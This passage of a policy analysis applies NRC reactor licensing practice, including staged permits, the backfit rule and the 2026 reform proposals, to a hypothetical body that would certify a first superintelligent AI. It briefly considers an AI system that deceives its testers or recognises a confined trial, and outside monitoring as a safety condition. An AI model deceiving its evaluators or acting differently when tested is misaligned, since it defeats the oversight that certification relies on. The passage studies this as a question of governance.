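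| Estimated danger before the trial | Share the trial must expose, 5% threshold | Share the trial must expose, 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (each of the middle six) | No trial needed | No trial needed |
| 4.8% (the panel's average) | No trial needed | 80% |
| 20% (each pessimist) | 79% | 96% |

Staged permission can therefore turn the panel's refusal under a 1% threshold into a limited certificate, but only if the body believes that the trial would expose at least 80% of unsafe systems. The pessimists would accept the trial only if they put that share at 96% or more. A pessimist who expects the system to deceive its testers may put it near zero, and would then consider a confined trial no better than a launch.

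The experts would then be debating the narrower question of how well a particular trial detects faults, rather than whether superintelligence is dangerous. Tests with planted faults could help to measure this. But most of the pessimists' objection still applies to a system clever enough to recognise the trial.

Approving a project in stages can also make it harder to refuse later. A company that has spent billions on the first stage will press hard for the second, and the regulator will know how much a refusal would waste. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would let companies start building as soon as the agency formally accepts their application for review, subject to safety, security and environmental conditions. This would save time on good projects, but companies would have more money at stake by the time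 the NRC decided.

### How the backfit rule limits new demands

The NRC also has a rule about its own strictness, *§ 50.109 Backfitting* in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations). A *backfit* is a change to a plant, its design or its procedures that the agency requires after issuing a permit or licence, because of a new regulation or a new interpretation of an old one.

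Before ordering most backfits, the NRC must show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public or national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs to the plant. The analysis can cover the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, the cost of installation and lost operating time, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run. The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator rather than the company.

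This balancing stops at a safety floor. The NRC doesn't need to show that the benefits justify the costs in three situations:

1. The change is necessary to make the plant comply with its licence, existing rules or the company's own written commitments.
2. The change is necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining what counts as adequate.

If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it whatever the cost. It has to explain in writing why the exception applies, but in an emergency it can act first and explain later.

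Cost plays a small part even in meeting the minimum standard of adequate protection. When there are two ways to meet it, the company can usually choose either. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost in choosing between them, but it cannot use cost as a reason to leave the plant below the minimum.

The rule protects only companies that already have a permit or licence, so an exact copy wouldn't help a developer asking for its first certificate. But a certifying body could apply the same test to every condition it attached to a certificate, including a developer's first.

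Suppose the body did so with a floor of 5% and a ratio of 19 to 1. The system on which the nine experts disagreed has an estimated danger of 4.8%, which meets the floor, so it gets a certificate. The pessimists then ask for outside monitoring that would reduce the danger by one percentage point. At this ratio, that reduction is worth about a fifth of the benefit of a safe system, so the body should require the monitoring if it would sacrifice less than that. A second condition that reduced the danger by just 0.05 points would be justified only if it sacrificed less than about 1% of the benefit, and the optimists might well win the argument against it.

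With a floor of 1%, the same system would fail, regardless of any medical cures it might produce. Optimists could still argue that the estimate was too high, and seven of the nine experts would probably agree. The backfit test thus leaves the panel's verdict unchanged but can remove conditions that add little safety.

The backfit rule's weak point is its minimum standard, adequate protection, which the rule doesn't define and the NRC can redefine without weighing the costs. An optimist might suspect that a regulator who couldn't justify an expensive demand would relabel it as necessary for adequate protection. The NRC must explain the exception in writing, which makes this harder to do quietly but doesn't prevent it.

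Pessimists can complain that the test is applied to one demand at a time. Ten changes that each removed 5% of the remaining risk would together remove 40%, yet each might be too small to count as a substantial increase in protection. A certifying body could address this complaint by letting pessimists submit several demands as a package.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The backfit rule was still the July 2024 version in mid-July 2026, but the NRC has been limiting what it can demand under related rules. The 2025 executive order told it to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once a company has started building. In response, the agency proposed in July 2026 to stop ordering changes to already certified designs on the ground that they would make reactors more standardised. A pessimist with a specific warning would lose little, because a lack of standardisation doesn't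 mean that a design is unsafe.

The proposal would also let companies make more design changes without special permission. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC based this partly on experience with two recent reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4. Some of the changes that needed approval there may not have mattered to safety. This is evidence for the optimists' side, because the regulator itself doubts that some of its strictness improved safety.

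The rule was not yet final in October 2026. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in July that he expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

A companion proposal would do more to change the balance between caution and cost. Plants must currently keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. The NRC wants to drop this duty but keep the limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Officials told reporters that the duty had led to excessive caution and open-ended demands at very low doses. The agency would instead specify when a plant needs additional controls.

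A certifying body that copied this change would keep its floor but lose the general duty to look for cheap improvements above it. In the example with a 5% floor, nobody would have to ask for the monitoring that reduced the danger from 4.8% to 3.8%, even if it cost almost nothing. Regulators might accept that for radiation, where they can measure each dose and compare it with a limit. The estimated danger of a first superintelligence could easily be wrong, and a system that seemed to clear the floor might be below it, so the body would have more reason to keep asking for cheap precautions.

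The recent changes also show how a government that wants a technology can turn a process for hearing complaints of excess strictness into a campaign against strict rules. The order told the NRC to balance safety against nuclear energy's economic and national security benefits. The NRC estimates that its licensing proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Companies can document what a rule costs them far more easily than anyone can measure a small rise in the chance of an accident. A certifying body that heard such complaints would therefore need experts independent of the developer to estimate the added danger before it relaxed a condition.
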